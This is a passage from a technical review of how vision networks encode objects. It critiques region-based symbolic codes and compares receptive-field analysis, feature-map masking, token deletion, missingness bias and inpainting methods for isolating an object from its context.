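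The last block would probably give good predictions whether or not the network works with symbols. ResNet18 computes its answer by averaging that block's activation vectors over the grid and applying one more layer, so the vectors must contain a lot of information about the class, and clustering preserves much of it. Good predictions therefore don't show that any part of the network treats all the vectors in a cluster alike, as it would if the symbols were the network's actual code.

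A direct test would replace each activation vector in the last block with the average vector of its cluster and check whether the classifier still gives the same answer. If it does, the differences within a cluster have little effect on the network's output. A further test would replace the leopard vectors with those of a jaguar symbol and check whether the answer changes to jaguar. Lee and Vijayan report neither experiment. They describe their aim as finding positive evidence that symbols exist and exploring possible uses for them.

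### Would the symbols be worse without the boxes?

The paper also doesn't compare symbols from isolated objects with symbols from whole photographs. The reason for using STCert is the fourth assumption, that a symbol has to come from the object's own region. The only test of this assumption, the one on cropped regions described in the previous section, doesn't show that the boxes improve the symbols. There appears to be no later version or published replication of the paper.

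The 78 classes include the great white shark, the tiger shark and the hammerhead. The boxes around these sharks will usually contain water in the corners, and a symbol for water would help distinguish sharks from trucks and beetles. Some of the 80.5 percent may therefore come from the background left in the boxes, though nobody has measured how much.

The simplest comparison would run the same procedure on whole photographs, dividing each full feature map into nine cells. But isolation could succeed even if the boxes didn't give higher accuracy. Context helps to predict a class, so whole photographs might well give better predictions but worse symbols, meaning that more of the symbols would stand for water.

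Taking boxes of the same size from elsewhere in the same photographs would be more informative. If symbols from these background boxes predicted the label nearly as well, most of the codes could represent surroundings. A researcher could also compare leopards photographed in trees with leopards photographed on grass. If the isolation is good, their boxes should mostly produce the same symbols.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar objects

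Lee and Vijayan also use the table to judge whether the network's answer is likely to be right. Their expected symbol score for a class j is P(j) above, the average of P(S, j) over the region's nine symbols. Scores in the last block were clearly higher when the network was right than when it was wrong. Combining the scores from all four blocks separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the last block's scores alone.

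Softmax makes each row of the table sum to 1 across the classes, so the score doesn't measure which symbols to expect from a known class, as Lee and Vijayan say it does. A symbol that appears in every leopard region, and equally often in the regions of all 78 classes, contributes only 1/78 to the leopard score, even though anyone who knows the object is a leopard should expect that symbol. A low score can mean that a region's symbols are common in all classes, rather than unusual for the class being scored.

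The score also cannot detect an error when the network names an object that is in the photograph but isn't the labelled one, such as "paddle" for the canoe photograph. If a photograph labelled "leopard" also shows a jeep, another of the 78 classes, the network may answer "jeep". That answer counts as wrong, but the symbols from the jeep's region will probably give it a high score. The prediction test has the same flaw, because each region takes the label of its photograph.

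To test unfamiliar objects, Lee and Vijayan took 18 classes from NINCO, a dataset of objects chosen to fall outside ImageNet's classes. They used the symbols in the last block to predict one of the 78 familiar classes for each object, which was necessarily wrong. They then calculated the score for that class in the three earlier layers, expecting the layers to agree on familiar objects and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The scores for unfamiliar objects were substantially lower in all the networks they tested.

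However, they found the unfamiliar objects by giving Grounding DINO their true names. Someone who needs a warning that an object is unfamiliar wouldn't know its name. A realistic test would start from the network's predicted label. If the network classified an unknown animal as a leopard, the detector would have to search for "leopard" and might return a poor box or none.

The familiar objects, from the Mixed_13 test set, had passed STCert's second check, but Lee and Vijayan mention no such check for the unfamiliar ones. This could also explain some of the difference in scores.

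In a last experiment with NINCO, Lee and Vijayan randomly split the symbols from its 18 classes in half, built a new table from one half and used it to predict the classes in the other. Over 100 random splits, accuracy was around 40 to 50 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. This suggests that symbols learned from leopards and trucks also describe things the network never trained on, so they can't simply be class names in another form. The accuracy could be somewhat inflated if regions from the same photograph ended up in both halves, which the paper doesn't rule out.

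The last block's symbols predicted the original classes about as well on adversarial images as they had before the attack, but the regions came from the labels of the unaltered photographs.

### Codes computed from the whole image

Other researchers have recently looked for codes without isolating anything. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run K-means separately on the activations of several layers, with each image as one point. An image's code is the list of clusters it falls into, such as 2→5→1.

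One of their experiments amounts to a test with two objects. They pasted patches onto pictures of cats and dogs, usually red for cats and blue for dogs, and trained a small network to tell the animals apart. Its accuracy was 96.5 percent but fell to 54 percent when they randomised the patch colours, so the network had learned to use the patch. The cluster paths reflected this. Of the 4,578 pictures in one path, 4,576 had a blue patch and 4,526 showed a dog.

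A researcher who drew boxes around the animals and excluded the patches could have missed the one thing the network relied on. A code for the whole image was therefore the right tool here, though it would be the wrong one for finding what represents the dog.

The paths also reflect the background in more ordinary photographs. In a network that classified celebrities by hair colour, one path contained mostly dirty-blond women in front of warm, earth-toned backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people misclassified as blond. A second path contained platinum-blond people in front of stark black or white backdrops. Kroeger and Bindschaedler think the hue of the background and the person's gender probably caused the errors on the first path.

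The safari photograph would get one cluster per layer, with no separate entries for the leopard and the jeep. If the training images included many similar scenes, the photograph might fall into a cluster of safari pictures. Otherwise it would join the leopards, the jeeps, or other pictures with yellow grass, depending on which cluster centre was nearest. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used only 20 clusters in each of the three earlier layers, and a language model described some of them with phrases such as "Cool blue hues". With so few clusters, a pair of objects would be unlikely to have its own cluster.

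In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) reduce each neuron to a single bit, 1 if its input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. An input's code is the list of bits for all the neurons. For each class, they collect the codes that its training examples produce and describe this set with polynomials that equal zero for every code in the set and not for others. These polynomials form the class's neural ideal.

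Their small example is a network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Neurons x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, x₃ is on if at least one input is on, and x₄ is on if both are. The answer is "yes" for the codes 1010 and 0110. Both codes satisfy

x₄ = 0,  1 − x₃ = 0,  x₁x₂ = 0,  1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0

and no other code satisfies all four equations. The equations therefore give the network's rule in readable form: x₄ must be off, x₃ must be on, and exactly one input must be on.

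Yerrapati and colleagues present a theorem that the polynomials identify a class in the same way for larger networks. Their proof assumes that inputs from different classes never share a code, which may not be true. They also show that the set of codes stops changing once the training data are large enough, but this follows because the number of possible codes is finite. Their network for handwritten digits has 80 hidden neurons, which allows about 10²⁴ codes, so a realistic dataset could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

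Such a network would produce one code for the whole scene with the leopard and the jeep. Codes have to match exactly, so if the jeep switched on even one neuron that is off for a leopard alone, the polynomials built from lone leopards would generally reject the scene. The handwritten digits don't raise this problem because each image shows one digit on an empty background.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, split every activation into its sign and its size. They classified test images by finding the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer. On three collections of small images, this method was about as accurate as the full network when the network was wide and deep enough.

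They also tested whether the networks depend on the signs, evidence that is missing for the symbols. Flipping 20 percent of the signs reduced accuracy to about chance. When they replaced the size of every activation with a random number but kept the original signs, a ResNet18 still classified 93 to 95 percent of images correctly. The comparison isn't quite even, because they restored the correct signs at every layer in the second test but let the effects of the flipped signs spread in the first. Networks without ResNet's shortcut connections also lost more accuracy from random sizes, between 32 and 36 points for three of the four activation functions they tried.

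In convolutional networks, the sign code retains some information about position. Göring and colleagues divide each feature map into four quarters and assign each quarter the sign of the majority of its positions. A leopard on the left and a jeep on the right would affect different bits, as long as each is large enough. On an 8 × 8 map, a quarter has 16 positions, so a channel that is positive at only eight of them counts as negative. The code would therefore miss a small leopard and reflect the grass around it. ROI pooling with a maximum has the opposite problem, since a single strongly active position on the grass can set the value for a whole cell.

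A code for the whole image can also record two objects separately if the method processes regions separately before combining them. *Deep Attributes from Context-Aware Regional Neural Codes* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2015) did this nine years before the symbols. An algorithm proposed many regions in a photograph, without needing a class name, and a classifier trained on ImageNet processed each region as a separate picture. The classifier produced 1,000 class probabilities for each region, and the method kept the highest probability for each class across all regions. The safari photograph would get high values for both "leopard" and "jeep", though the combined list wouldn't show which region produced which value.

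These codes are built from the network's outputs, not from patterns in its hidden layers, so they can't show how the network represents a leopard internally. Luo and colleagues divided regions into target, context and clutter in order to classify images accurately. In their example, a picture of a horse also shows a person and a car. The person is useful context for recognising the horse, while the car is clutter. The horse becomes clutter when the car is the target.

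To make this division automatically, they trained a classifier for each category on the combined codes, then used its weights to score every region. They kept the highest-scoring regions, combined those again and retrained the classifier. The method selects regions by how much they help the classification, whether or not they show the animal, so a river that often appears with tigers could score well and remain in the code for "tiger".

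## What a region of a feature map still contains from outside the region

In a deep layer, the receptive field of a position on the tiger is usually much larger than the tiger, so activations inside even a perfect outline of the tiger can depend on the rest of the image. Lee and Vijayan select neurons "whose receptive fields correspond to ROIs" and assume that an object's symbol comes from the object's own region, which suggests that ignoring every activation outside the outline is enough to isolate the tiger.

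### How far a receptive field reaches

The size of a receptive field depends on two properties of each layer. The kernel size k is the width of its filters, and the stride s is the number of positions a filter moves between one output and the next. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) explains how to carry the calculation from layer to layer. In the usual form, it is

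r_new = r_old + (k − 1) × j_old

j_new = j_old × s

where r is the width of the receptive field in pixels and j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. Both start at 1. For ResNet18, the calculation gives:

| Stage | Filters | Calculation | Receptive field | Distance between positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 1 + 6 × 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 | 11 | 4 |
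| First block | four layers of 3 × 3 | 11 + 4 × 8 | 43 | 4 |
| Second block | four layers of 3 × 3, the first with stride 2 | 43 + 8 + 3 × 16 | 99 | 8 |
| Third block | the same | 99 + 16 + 3 × 32 | 211 | 16 |
| Fourth block | the same | 211 + 32 + 3 × 64 | 435 | 32 |

The input is only 224 pixels wide. With standard padding, 36 of the 49 positions in the last block can respond to every pixel of the photograph. The other 13, in the top row and the left column, miss only a strip six pixels wide on the opposite side.

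Suppose the tiger is 64 pixels wide and 64 high. In the first block it covers 16 by 16 positions, but only the middle 5 by 5 or 6 by 6, between 10 and 14 percent of them, have receptive fields that lie entirely on the tiger. From the second block on, no position does, because the receptive field is wider than the tiger. In the last block the tiger covers only two or three positions on each side, and all of them can respond to the river.

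### Most of the influence comes from the centre

These figures show which pixels can affect an activation, however weakly. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied how strongly each pixel affects an activation by calculating how much the activation changes when the pixel changes slightly. They call the area with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field and the full area the theoretical receptive field. However, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* uses "effective" for the full area.

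Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths lead from them to the activation. Take a single row of pixels and two layers whose filters are three pixels wide. The number of paths from each of the five pixels is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With three layers it is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, influence is proportional to the number of paths, and with more layers it approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of

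√(n(k² − 1)/12)

where n is the number of layers. With four times as many layers, the bell curve becomes twice as wide, but the theoretical receptive field becomes about four times as wide. Larger strides widen the effective field, while shortcut connections like those in ResNet make it smaller.

Luo and colleagues also measured trained networks. A ResNet that labels street scenes pixel by pixel had a theoretical receptive field of 505 pixels. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 afterwards, which is still less than a third of the theoretical width.

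If the same proportion held for ResNet18's last block, the effective field would be about 130 pixels across. Assuming its edge lies two standard deviations from the centre, a 64-pixel tiger would supply just under half of the total influence on a position in its middle and about a third on a position at its edge. This is a rough estimate from a different network trained for a different task, but it suggests that small objects remain badly mixed with their surroundings.

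The bell curve also describes the average effect, over many inputs, of small changes to pixels. A particular unit can still depend heavily on something far from its centre, as the unit that responds to grass near animals apparently does.

In an example from *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), the object detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat "zebra", based on the activations at a single grid position. The researchers first set every pixel outside the cat's box to zero, and the label stayed the same. When they also zeroed the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". But randomising the intensities outside the box changed the label to "dog", so the activations at that position did depend on pixels outside the box, even though zeroing those pixels alone hadn't changed the label.

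### Masking the feature maps at every layer

If influence from outside the region enters layer by layer, a researcher can try to suppress it at each layer instead of only at the end. Wallenberg and Forssén did this in *Attentional Masking for Pre-trained Deep Networks* for a robot that has to name the objects on a table one at a time.

They used VGG-F, a network similar to AlexNet, with its convolutional layers already trained on ImageNet. Behind these they placed a pooling layer that takes maxima over grids of 1, 4, 16 and 64 cells, and they trained two new layers to distinguish 11 classes. A mask of the target object passes through the network alongside the photograph, which shows how much of the input to each position comes from the target. The method multiplies each activation by this share, then blends the result with the original:

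R = μ × R_masked + (1 − μ) × R_original

Suppose an activation is 10, a quarter of its input comes from the target, and μ is 0.8. The masked value is 2.5, and the blend is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. Wallenberg and Forssén chose μ separately for each layer, using training images with many objects.

They tested the method on 892 objects in 528 photographs from PASCAL-S, a collection with hand-drawn outlines. They also tested it on 40 images from the robot's cameras, each showing a target toy and three others. The table gives the lowest error for each kind of masking as a fraction of the error without a mask, so 1 would mean no improvement.

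| Where the mask applies | PASCAL-S, several objects | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, along the outline | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Photograph, along a box | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Second layer only | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Finest pooling grid only | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| All convolutional layers and pooling grids | 0.54 | 0.04 |

A network without a mask gives one answer for the whole scene, so when there are four objects, it can be right about at most one of them. Its error on the robot images is therefore at least 75 percent, and masking at all levels must have reduced it to roughly 3 or 4 percent. However, 40 images of four toys on a plain background are an easy test.

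Masking only the finest pooling grid is the closest to reading activations by location, and it helped least. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the coarser grids were unmasked and still passed on information from the other objects. But the gap between this method and masking at all levels is large enough to suggest that masking only at the end is too late.

In photographs of a single object, every kind of masking improved accuracy unless the mask was much too small, and extra background in the mask had no clear benefit. In photographs of several objects, masking at all levels with a reasonably accurate mask was about as accurate as the unmasked network was on single objects. Wallenberg and Forssén enlarged and shrank the masks to simulate errors. Masks that were too small reduced accuracy, though less than when the researchers cut the object out of the photograph. Masks that were too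 large reduced it gradually as they included more of the other objects. The robot's own masks sometimes omitted part of the toy or included background, but masking at all levels still made the fewest errors.

Multiplying an activation by 0.25 weakens it but doesn't separate the tiger's contribution from the river's, which is a problem for studying codes, though not for using the method in a robot. Masking the earlier layers removes some of the river before the two mix, but it also produces activations that the network never computes for an ordinary photograph.

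### Patches that exchange information from the first layer

In a standard vision transformer, every patch can attend to all the others, so each patch's theoretical receptive field is the whole image after one layer.

Some patches even stop describing their own part of the picture. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) describes an earlier finding that very large models trained with DINOv2, a method for training on unlabeled images, store information about the whole image in patches that otherwise contain little new information. A patch of plain water could therefore contain information about the tiger. Newer models have extra vectors called registers, which belong to no patch and are meant to hold this information instead.

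Transformers could still keep objects apart if each patch mainly exchanged information with patches of the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the vectors of two patches reveal that they belong to one object. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations without changing the network. It computes

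P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

where x and y are the two patch vectors, the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. This kind of probe can compare every feature of one patch with every feature of the other.

On photographs from ADE20K, always answering "different" is right for 72.6 percent of pairs. The probe reached:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
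| DINOv2, large version | 90.2% |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 82.9% |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing patches | 76.3% |

The probe removed about 64 percent of the constant answer's errors for DINOv2, but only 38 percent for CLIP. All four models are vision transformers, so the weak result for MAE suggests that the ability depends on how a model is trained.

The probe did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class, so the vectors contain information beyond the class. In a test picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the individual cars best. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. The last layers of this model are therefore probably a poor choice for separating one tiger from another.

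Li and colleagues then used the probe to extract the part of each patch vector that indicates which object the patch belongs to, and shuffled these parts among the patches of a photograph. They measured the effect by training new output layers to outline objects. The mean IoU for individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent, and for classes from 44.1 to 39.2 percent. The error that DINOv2 minimises in training rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced each part with the average for the patch's true object, the mean IoU for individual objects rose to 37.0 percent.

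The shuffling shows that this part of the vector contains something useful, though it may also contain other information about the patch. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

Encoding which patches belong together also doesn't keep information about other objects out of a patch's vector. Attention weights correlated with the probe's scores in the middle layers, but the highest reported correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the weights. Tiger patches and river patches can therefore still exchange a lot of information.

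The signal also weakens with distance. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how confidently a probe links pairs of patches from the same object. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability for large objects fell from 0.74 for pairs less than three patches apart to 0.50 for pairs more than 22 apart. The tiger's head and tail may therefore be hard to recognise as one object from their vectors alone.

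Probes were 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart patches from two objects of the same class, such as two tigers, than patches from objects of different classes. The gap remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances or objects of equal size, and it was about twice the gap found by comparing the vectors' similarity directly. A patch may therefore be a poor guide to which tiger it came from, even if it reliably indicates "tiger".

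### Reading codes patch by patch

A patch vector may encode both fur and water. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into features, can identify both. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features, for the second-to-last layer of a CLIP model. The model divides a photograph into 14 × 14 patches, and PatchSAE processes each patch separately, so a researcher can map where every feature is active. In two photographs of hens, for example, one feature was active on both birds, while features for "yellow" and "net" each appeared in only one of the photographs.

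Lim and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for classification. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.3 to 64.8 percent when they replaced the layer's vectors with PatchSAE's reconstruction. Removing the features most active for each class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features had little effect.

However, they ranked a class's features by counting active patches across whole photographs. Suppose a tiger covers 10 patches in each of 100 photographs, and a river covers 20 patches in 60 of them. The tiger feature gets a count of 1,000 and the water feature 1,200, so water ranks first for the class "tiger". Having a separate list for each patch makes it possible to count only the patches inside the tiger's outline, which would exclude the river's patches.

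This still leaves features that are active on the tiger because of something elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) shows a feature named "Despair" whose strongest activation was on a patch of floor in the background. Tracing the activation back through the network showed that it came mainly from a region of spilled pills. A map of activations would have suggested that the feature detects floors.

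The risk probably grows with depth. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) applied the PatchSAE procedure to six layers of a larger, 24-layer CLIP model. Early features mostly captured colours and simple textures, middle ones objects, and late ones whole scenes. The paper used layer 18 for its case studies because that layer's features matched objects well. In the last few layers, a tiger patch may activate a "riverbank" feature that correctly describes the scene but not the patch.

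In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tried to measure which features depend on context. They took two crops of a photograph, one shifted a single patch to the right and down, so that the overlapping patches had identical pixels but slightly different surroundings. For each feature, they normalised the two activation maps to the same total and calculated how far activity would have to move to turn one map into the other, so features whose activity stays in place score low.

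In the smallest CLIP model, about 30 percent of the 24,576 features scored above the cut-off that Ro and colleagues chose for context-dependent features. They treated the rest as stable. When they removed the stable features from the patch vectors, the mean IoU for labelling pixels fell from 25.9 to 11.7 percent. Removing the context-dependent features left it almost unchanged, at 26.0 percent. This supports the idea that the stable features describe what is in each patch.

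A low score is still weak evidence that a feature is unaffected by the neighbouring object. On a 14 × 14 grid, shifting the crop replaces only 27 of the 196 patches, all at the border, so the tiger and the river both stay in view. Normalising the maps also hides changes in strength, so a feature that doubled its activation on every tiger patch would score zero. A feature can also score high for reasons unrelated to its neighbours, because the shift changes the position code that the network adds to each patch.

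### Swapping the neighbour

A more direct test is to replace the river with something else and measure how much the activations in the tiger's region change. The tiger's pixels must stay the same and in the same place, so that any change in those activations comes from outside the region.

Replacing the river with another scene is safer than leaving the area blank. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) examined the vectors that models use to find pictures of similar objects. With the background visible, the vectors from a large DINOv2 model were closest to those of other objects in the same category. When removing the background made the search fail, the vectors were closest to those of objects photographed on plain backgrounds. A blank area evidently acts as context too. But performance still fell sharply with fills that preserved some statistics of the original background, so the editing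 itself can have an effect.

*ContextShift* (2026), a test for object detectors, offers a way to make the new pictures. It keeps the objects, blends them into natural backgrounds that contain no detectable objects, and calculates how well each object fits its new setting. Researchers could use similar pictures to study units, adding a chosen neighbouring object where needed.

To express the result as one number per unit, they could adapt a score from *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), which compares a network's features before and after blacking out part of a photograph. Restricted to the tiger's positions, it becomes

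change = Σ|a′ − a| / Σ|a|

where a is the activation in the original photograph and a′ the activation after the swap. The sums run over all the tiger's positions in all the photographs.

The number needs two comparisons. Swapping the river for another river shows how much of the change comes from editing and from small differences between rivers. Swapping the tiger for another animal while keeping the river shows how strongly the unit depends on the object itself. Suppose a unit has activations of 10, 8 and 6 at three positions:

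| Swap | New activations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| River for another river | 10, 7, 6 | 1/24 = 0.04 |
| River for rocks | 7, 8, 5 | 4/24 = 0.17 |
| Tiger for zebra | 4, 2, 3 | 15/24 = 0.63 |

This unit depends mainly on the animal, but replacing the river with rocks changes its activity about a quarter as much as replacing the tiger does.

For Lee and Vijayan's codes, a researcher would repeat the ROI pooling after the swap and count how many of the nine symbols change. The corners of a box contain background, which the swap changes, so the test is fair only for cells that lie entirely on the tiger. With PatchSAE, the researcher would compare the lists of features active on the tiger's patches before and after the swap.

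Swapping a neighbouring object only once can miss its influence. If a unit averages its responses to the objects in view and responds equally to rivers and rocks, replacing one with the other changes nothing, even though both lower its response to the tiger. Testing several different neighbours, including some that the unit responds to strongly on their own, makes this mistake less likely. The cat that YOLOv3 took for a zebra shows the risk of relying on a single replacement.

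In ResNet18, researchers can also use the arithmetic to check the experiment. The edit can't change first-block activations at positions more than 21 pixels from the nearest edited pixel. If those activations do change, the researcher has accidentally altered the tiger or misaligned the two photographs.

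## Removing the other objects from the image before the network sees it

If the river's pixels never enter the network, they can't influence the activations on the tiger. The table compares the four main ways to keep them out, using a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a tiger beside a river, where the tiger occupies a 64 × 64 box.

| Operation | What it excludes | What it adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
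| Filling everything outside the outline with one colour | All surroundings | A hard edge around the tiger, and a blank area of at least 92% of the picture |
| Cropping to the box and enlarging | Everything outside the box | A tiger 3.5 times as wide, with some background left in the corners |
| Painting the river out | The river | Invented grass or rocks, which may activate units of their own |
| Pasting the tiger onto a neutral background | All surroundings | A hard edge, and a new background with its own associations |

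Pasting the tiger onto plain grey without moving or resizing it gives the same picture as a grey fill, so tests of grey fill also apply to this simplest kind of pasting. Cropping avoids the blank area, but a unit that responds to narrow stripes may stop responding when enlarging the crop makes them 3.5 times as wide. All four operations also remove context that the network may need, as the canoes that failed Second Thought Certification suggest.

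### When the blank area becomes evidence

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how blanking parts of an image affects a classifier's answers. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they deleted the patches' vectors, called tokens, before any information passed between patches. The remaining tokens kept their position codes, and the transformer processed a shorter list.

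With a random half of the patches removed from each image, ResNet-50 gave a few unrelated answers far too often, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the photograph removed, most of its answers had little to do with those it gave for the full photograph. Its answers changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, because the network responds to the pattern of missing patches instead of what remains visible. ViT-S still spread its answers evenly over the classes. When it changed an answer, the new one was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

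Grey, a random colour and random pixels produced results similar to black. Blurring caused less bias, but a blurred river is still recognisable as a river. ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out patches, though not as well as when the tokens were deleted. Some of its advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself or its training rather than from deleting tokens.

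Training ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out made its answers much more stable. This is useful for building a reliable classifier, but it produces a different network from the original ResNet-50, whose units a researcher may want to study.

Scattered black squares, which can resemble a crossword, are a harsher test than a single tiger on a blank background. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches. In a test closer to isolating an object, they took 21,634 COCO photographs of people and removed the area inside each person's bounding box, except where it overlapped another object's box. They then checked whether the network still predicted the same other objects. The transformer's predictions changed less than ResNet-50's. But a network that uses a person as evidence for a skateboard should change its predictions when the person is removed, so the transformer may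 be less biased by the gap or may depend less on context.

Deleting tokens also solves the transformer's leakage problem from the previous section, since the tiger's patches can't take information from deleted river patches. But deletion is less precise along the object's outline. Jain and colleagues delete every token that contains any part of the removed area. If the edges of a 64 × 64 square fall inside patches, this would leave only the 3 × 3 patches completely within it, or 56 percent of its area.

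### Layer masking

Convolutional networks have no tokens to delete, but Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, get a similar effect by passing a mask through the network along with the photograph. To isolate a tiger, for example, they set everything outside it to zero before each convolution, then fill a narrow border around it with averages of the neighbouring values. The border is just wide enough to keep the layer's filters from responding to the sudden drop to zero as if it were an edge in the picture.

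After each layer, layer masking updates the mask so that every position that depends on at least one unmasked value is unmasked. This alone would make the unmasked region grow quickly, but at ResNet's shortcut connections a position stays unmasked only if it is unmasked on both paths, which keeps the region close to the object's size. The last step corrects the average over the feature map. If a channel has activation 10 at the tiger's 4 positions and 0 at the other 45, the ordinary average is 40/49, or about 0.8. Layer masking divides this by the share of unmasked positions, 4/49, and recovers 10.

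Wallenberg and Forssén also masked every layer. They only weakened activations that mixed the target with its surroundings, while layer masking excludes the river's values from the calculation.

The next table shows the gain for ResNet-50. Each number is roughly the network's average accuracy as more of the photograph is removed, from none to all of it.

| What goes first | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
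|---|---|---|---|
| Random square patches | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| The least important square patches | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| The least important irregular segments | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.806 |

With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70 percent accuracy after a random half of its patches were removed. The large gain in the first row is weak evidence about isolating a tiger. The last row is closer to that task, because the segments follow boundaries in the picture and the background tends to be removed first. Layer masking gained only about two points over grey fill in that row. A researcher who cuts along a good outline may therefore lose little accuracy by using grey, at least in the network's final answer. Individual units could still respond to the edge of the grey area without changing that answer.

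The shape of a blank area can also reveal what it covers. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the labelled object and measured ResNet-50's accuracy, then cut the same mask into four pieces, swapped the pieces in opposite corners and measured again. An intact mask in the shape of sunglasses helped the network answer "sunglasses", especially when the mask was black or grey. Layer masking revealed the least about the shape. The mask's colour can also mislead the network, which mistook prairie grouse covered in black for black grouse. Blanking out a jeep beside a leopard could likewise leave a jeep-shaped patch that still activates a jeep unit.

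### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the comparison between the two kinds of network. It shows partly masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified but transformers with deleted tokens still classified correctly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Transformers aren't immune if they receive blank pixels. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a transformer correctly found a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible, the answer changed to "healthy". They measure such shifts with a formula that Jain and colleagues had also used:

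bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of images that the network assigns to class c before masking, q(c) is the share afterwards, and the sum runs over all classes. If "healthy" and "tumour" each make up half of the answers before masking and "healthy" makes up 90 percent afterwards, the bias is about 0.37. The measure misses errors that cancel out. If masking makes the network label ten healthy scans "tumour" and ten tumour scans "healthy", the shares stay the same and the bias is 0.

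Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adding one small layer after the trained network, which they train to turn the scores for a masked image into the network's answer for the full image. They report that this often works as well as retraining the whole network, or better, and conclude that the bias can be a superficial effect in the network's output. The correction doesn't help with studying units, because it leaves every activation inside the network unchanged. It could also hide a real effect of the missing context, since the added layer learns to reproduce the network's answers for the full image.

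### Painting out one object at a time

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects to measure how much a network relies on context. They took hand-drawn object outlines from COCO, widened them slightly, and used a second network to fill the gaps with plausible background. They didn't remove objects covering at least 30 percent of the image, because the second network would have had to invent too much. In street and landscape photographs, they also kept roads, skies and seas. These rules would usually allow the canoe to be removed, but often not the river.

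Their classifier gives each of COCO's 80 classes its own score, so it can detect a keyboard and a monitor in the same photograph. For every object, they made one picture without it and several that kept it but removed one of its neighbours. A classifier that recognises keyboards by their appearance should give all the pictures with a keyboard a higher "keyboard" score than the one without.

In 34 percent of cases, at least one picture that contained the object scored lower than the picture without it. This strict test is easier to fail when a photograph has many other objects to remove, but in 24 percent of cases even the average score of the pictures with the object was lower than the score of the picture without it. In one example, the keyboard score was 4.67 when only the monitors remained and 1.99 when only the keyboard remained. The classifier failed the strict test for the computer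 mouse more than 90 percent of the time, although it was very good at finding mice in ordinary photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs evidently can't show whether the network detects the mouse or the desk around it.

Some of these failures could come from the painting itself. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a network asked to fill the gap where a dog's snout was may draw another snout. Shetty and colleagues found that painting out cars noticeably changed how a second network outlined roads in 21 percent of photographs and sidewalks in 22 percent. They checked their results on unedited photographs, where the network's sidewalk outlines had an IoU of 0.67 when cars were present and 0.40 when they were not. Training on edited pictures raised the IoU without cars to 0.46 and left the IoU with cars about the same, at 0.65, which suggests that the missing cars caused part of the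 gap. Streets without cars may also be harder to outline for other reasons.

Training on edited pictures also made the classifier depend less on context. When the training explicitly penalised wrong orderings, failures on the strict test fell from 34 to 25 percent overall, and from 95 to 36 percent for the mouse.

### Agents that edit pictures and read a unit

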